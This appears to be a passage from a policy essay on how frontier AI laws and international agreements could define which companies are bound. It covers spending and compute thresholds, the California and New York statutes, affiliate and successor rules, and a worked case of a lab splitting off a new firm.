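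They also point to risks that do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Rules about models would not cover either failure. Such rules also have to define when a modified model counts as a new one, whereas a company can report regularly on everything it is training, storing or deploying.

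Their sample law would cover any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because the law describes the firms it covers instead of naming them, a new firm that plans to spend $2 billion is covered without anyone having to discover it and vote to add it. This removes much of the delay that BIS had with Nettrix.

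A company could still divide its spending among several firms to keep each under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. Courts can sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owners, labour law can treat linked firms as one employer, and banking law tests for common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious, since only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

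This works well against a lab that splits its accounts among companies it still runs, but less well against a new firm with its own management. Nettrix's origins were fairly obvious too, yet BIS took more than five years to list it. Regulators also need the authority and the will to act on what they find.

### California and New York

Two American states already combine a company test with a model test. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. Among other things, they must give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the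 bill text published by the law firm Sidley Austin.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the policy group ARI, reports that three states now have laws on frontier safety plans.

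The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines affiliates by control. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same person controls both, directly or through intermediaries. The definition sets no ownership percentage that a company could stay below to avoid being an affiliate. The act also defines a "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert", which might let the state treat two cooperating firms as one developer.

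New York will also require large developers to file a statement with a new state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, they must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported facts change materially. The statement, a kind of record BIS did not have for Nettrix, must give every name under which the developer does business. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or who owned that much of it or its predecessors in the past five years.

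However, a developer must list its owners but not the companies it owns, so a lab that buys a large stake in another firm need not report the stake. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer has to list only owners of 50 percent or more.

### Agreements among companies and governments

Some recent proposals would rely on the labs' own promises. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on the limits and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

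Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not set the first limit or specify who would check compliance and what would happen if a lab broke the rules. It therefore also leaves open how the limits would apply to affiliates and successors. This would matter because OpenAI argues that cautious labs need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. If a limit applied only to the labs that signed, an investor who wanted to exceed it could fund a firm that had not signed.

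Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants and reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. A binding text would have to specify whether "Google" means the operating company, its parent Alphabet or its research arm Google DeepMind. BIS created similar uncertainty about which company it meant when it listed "Sense Time".

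Another idea is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that enforces rules under government supervision. In a design published by Lawfare, its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, so a new firm could not avoid them by declining to join. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, limits on the pace of development and evaluators who work inside the labs with employee-like access. Such evaluators could notice a research team preparing to leave, which an outside regulator might learn only from the press.

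International proposals are less specific about companies. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and proposes institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy and weapons. National regulators would scrutinise training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and only developers who accepted oversight would be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. Governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on taking part.

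A new firm with an unfamiliar name would then have to come forward to get the chips, as under BIS's 2025 rule for chip designers, instead of buying freely until officials found it.

### The case for regulating computing or territory

Many proposals start from computing power because regulators can measure it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define and verify. A high threshold also spares small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, so regulators can find the companies behind them by tracking those resources.

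Under this approach, a developer that changes its name or moves a project to a subsidiary still needs the same number of chips. Regulators could set limits for each training run, register large data centres, or do both. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in 2025, combined the two approaches. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it required reports on large training runs and on computing clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast internal networks. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would complete 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

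The threshold can quickly become outdated. The same paper reports that compute for frontier training has doubled about every six months, and it expresses doubt that regulators can reliably measure compute or use it to separate dangerous systems from safer ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many larger models at coding although it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. They also ask whether the count should include failed runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Labs would have reason to choose whichever answer kept them under the limit.

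A treaty could instead oblige each government to control all frontier training on its territory, whoever carries it out. Such a treaty would need no list of companies. But a developer in one country can rent servers in another, so governments would have to agree whether the developer's country, the data centre's country or both were responsible. They would also have to agree what to do about countries outside the treaty.

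All of these rules need a way to check compliance. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that verification makes enforcement fundamentally different for frontier AI than for earlier technologies with civilian and military uses. That objection also applies to company duties, since inspectors cannot supervise a developer they don't know about.

The best approach is to use computing or spending thresholds to identify developers, and then to govern what they do through duties on the company. California and New York already do this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way to decide which entities must meet which obligations, and says they are always a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the company but accept a mixed law as a sensible intermediate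 step.

### How far the comparison with export lists holds

An export listing mainly binds third parties. Thousands of suppliers have to work out whether a customer is the listed firm, usually with less information than the customer has. An AI agreement would bind the developer itself, requiring it to test its models, report incidents or stay below a limit. The developer knows its own subsidiaries and contracts, so it is much fairer to hold it strictly liable for an affiliate it failed to report than to hold an exporter liable for a shareholder it could not have found.

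If a developer broke the rules, a regulator might tell chip sellers and cloud companies to stop serving it. Like exporters, those suppliers would then have to work out whether other customers were its affiliates or successors, or the same firm under another name. A central register could reduce this problem, since there are few frontier developers and the regulator could publish the affiliates they had reported.

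An overly broad rule would do less harm under an agreement that only requires companies to test their models and report incidents than on the Entity List. An Entity List entry can cut off a firm's supplies, while a company covered by such an agreement can still buy chips, hire people and sell its products. If companies instead had to stop training above a certain capability, they could lose an enormous amount by being covered and gain as much by escaping through a new firm.

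A hostile government can impose an export listing without help from the company's home country, but a treaty usually can't bind a lab unless the lab's home government passes the law, inspects the offices and punishes violations. That government's involvement also gives enforcers the access to company registers, tax records and courts that BIS lacked in China.

The home government may also want to protect its firm. Russia cut the reporting duties of sanctioned companies, and Pakistan took more than a decade to ban Jamaat-ud-Dawa after the UN had listed it. If a lab's split gave one country an advantage, its government would have reason to accept the two firms as independent. Two governments may also disagree, as they have over Nexperia, where a business partner that obeys the Dutch court risks being sued in China. An agreement therefore needs a body that can investigate a disputed split without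 the home government's consent each time. The UN Panel of Experts lacked that protection, because Russia could end its work with one veto.

The comparison is most encouraging for AI's physical infrastructure. A frontier data centre is even harder to hide or replace than OMM's renamed ships, and renaming the company that runs it does not change its power supply. But model weights, unlike a ship's cargo, can be copied in full and run elsewhere. A regulator that watches only the data centre could miss a firm that has received a finished model, which takes far less computing to adapt than to train.

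### A lab that splits

Suppose an agreement binds a lab by name. The lab helps set up a new firm and keeps 49 percent of it, while unrelated investors own the rest. The lab licenses the weights of its best model to the firm, and 200 of the lab's researchers move there. The firm owns no data centre and rents its computing from two cloud companies. The lab trained the original model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the firm uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it.

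| Test | Is the new firm bound? | What someone has to know | Who is likely to know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named identity | No | The firm's legal name and registration | Anyone who can search the company register |
| 50 percent ownership | No, unless other bound companies own at least 1 percent | All shareholders, and whether any of them hold shares for the lab | The firm, its investors and perhaps the home government |
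| Control | It depends on the contracts | Board seats, vetoes, and whether the lab can end the licence | The lab, the firm and their lawyers |
| Succession | Yes, if the clause covers copied weights or large staff moves | What the licence covers, who moved and what they now work on | Both companies, and in part the tax authorities |
| Activity | It depends on whether the original training counts | Operations used by the firm and by the lab | Both companies, and each cloud company for its own share |

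Small changes in who owns the firm can change the ownership result. If a second bound lab buys 1 percent of the firm, a rule that adds stakes together covers the firm. If the first lab owned 60 percent last year and sold 11 percent to a friendly fund, a regulator would have to ask whether the sale was a sham, as OFAC does.

A lab could control a firm without owning a majority of its shares. If the lab holds 49 percent and can cancel the firm's model licence at a month's notice, the firm may have to follow the lab's instructions, because it cannot operate without the model. The looser of the UK's two control tests might cover such influence. But an irrevocable licence and an independent board would be evidence against control, even with the same stake. A regulator therefore needs to see the licence, the shareholder agreement and probably some internal messages, not just the share register.

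The move of 200 researchers is equally ambiguous, because they might be the core of the lab's frontier team or a group that built office software. The lab also loses only these staff. It keeps its own copy of the weights and carries on with its business, whereas xFusion took over Huawei's server business. A successor clause written for ordinary sales could therefore miss the firm.

Whether an activity rule covers the firm depends on whose computing the law counts. The firm's own work is only a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold, but the total for the improved model is 4.2 × 10²⁶. New York includes the original training run when it decides whether a modified model is a frontier model, but its definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The firm could therefore argue that it is not a frontier developer, even if the improved model is a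 frontier model, because the lab did most of the computing. The state could reply that the firm and the lab acted in concert and were one person. A treaty should specify whether the original training run counts towards the developer's total, rather than leave the question to litigation.

Even if the firm is a frontier developer, New York may not treat it as a large one in its first year, because it had no revenue the year before. If the lab controls the firm, the lab's revenue counts and the firm is large immediately. Otherwise, the heavier duties don't apply until the year after the firm's own revenue passes $500 million. A $1 billion spending threshold has a similar gap. The firm's $600 million for computing and $200 million for staff fall below the threshold unless the regulator adds the lab's spending.

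The two cloud companies cannot settle the matter either. Each sees how much computing the firm rents from it but not how much the firm rents from the other, and neither can be sure whose model weights the firm is using.

Whether the firm should be bound depends on the purpose of the duty. If the duty is meant to ensure that competent people test a dangerous model and guard its weights, the firm should be bound because it has the model, even if the lab has no influence over it. If the duty is meant to stop the lab from doing through others what it may not do itself, the lab's control over the firm matters much more. An agreement with both aims would need one test for possession of the model and another for control by the lab.

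### Drafting choices and their costs

#### Automatic extension with fast exclusions

The agreement should automatically extend a developer's duties to any company the developer controls or owns at least half of. The Huawei and SMIC cases show how quickly a list of named subsidiaries becomes incomplete. The agreement can cover fewer affiliates than the Affiliates Rule does, because duties about frontier models make sense only for affiliates that train, store or operate them. It could exempt a large technology group's shops and delivery companies, for example.

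Some affiliates will still be covered unfairly, and they need a quick way to get an exclusion. Nexperia had no realistic chance of getting one in time, and an international committee might be even slower than the American one. If only the United States and China were parties, a majority vote would require both to agree.

The agreement should therefore specify what happens if the two governments don't decide in time whether to exclude an affiliate. It could provisionally exclude an affiliate after 30 days if the affiliate accepts inspections and keeps its models separate from the parent's. The governments would then risk releasing some affiliates they had not properly examined. Keeping every affiliate bound until both governments agree avoids that risk but lets either one hold up a harmless business as leverage in a trade dispute.

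#### Successor clauses

Duties should also pass to anyone who receives a covered model's weights from a bound developer. The simplest method is to bar the developer from selling or licensing the weights unless the recipient accepts the same duties. In the example above, the new firm would then be bound from the day it received the model, and nobody would have to prove who controlled it. The lab would have to enforce the condition or be held responsible for breaking it.

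The clause could not work for weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download. Governments would have to either exempt open models, which would create a large loophole, or restrict their publication, which would hurt researchers and businesses that rely on them.

Staff moves need a lighter rule. Binding every firm that hires a lab's former employees would tie those employees to the lab, including any who want to leave because they think it is careless. If a large group leaves within a short time, the agreement could instead require their new firm to disclose its shareholders, contracts and planned training runs. Any number chosen for "large" will be arbitrary, and a firm can hire more slowly to stay below it.

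A buyer also needs a way to end duties that no longer serve a purpose, for instance after deleting the model. Otherwise successor clauses would discourage real divestments.

#### Permanent identifiers

Each bound company should have an identification number that stays the same when its name changes, and a public record of its aliases and affiliates. This would help a supplier recognise Zhipu under the name Z.ai, but it would not connect a newly founded company to an old one.

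Assigning identifiers to large data centres, and possibly to models, would be more useful. A regulator could then record which company operates a cluster, who rents most of it and which covered model a tenant brings. Inspectors would have to visit, because operators can move chips between buildings and users can remove any identifier from a copied model. Governments may also refuse to reveal the location and size of sites they consider important for national security. A confidential register would partly address that concern, but suppliers could not use it to check customers.

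#### A duty to report restructuring

New York's disclosure statement is a good starting point for a duty to report changes in a company. An agreement should also require information that the statement leaves out, including stakes that a developer owns in other AI firms, licences for frontier weights, large staff transfers and major computing contracts. Some of these reports, such as those on licences for weights, should come before the change takes effect, because a regulator cannot recover weights after a developer has shared them.

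Companies would have to hand over commercially sensitive plans, and many harmless deals would have to wait while officials read the forms. Reporting also relies on people to be honest even when they have the most to hide. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer first fails to file a required document. This is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any developer the state counts as large, so it may not deter one that expects to gain billions from a secret arrangement. Evaluators inside the lab and employees who are protected when they report violations could catch some false statements, but evaluators can also leak secrets.

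#### An activity trigger as a backstop

Finally, the agreement should bind anyone who trains or substantially improves a model using more than a set amount of computing, even if they have no link to a listed company. This covers honest newcomers, founders who have left a lab, and front companies whose owners nobody can trace. The total should include the computing used to train any licensed weights and all runs that the same people split among several cloud suppliers.

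The threshold will need regular revision. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier systems by performance, as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition adapts to progress better than a fixed number of operations, but a developer may not know before training whether its model will qualify. Governments could decide who must register before training based on the computing they plan to use, then decide who has further duties based on how the trained model performs.

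Enforcing the trigger would require cloud companies to identify their large customers and report unusual use, which would somewhat reduce the privacy of customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Better training methods will let more firms produce capable models with less computing. The regulator would then have to lower the threshold and supervise many more companies, or accept that some will go unsupervised.
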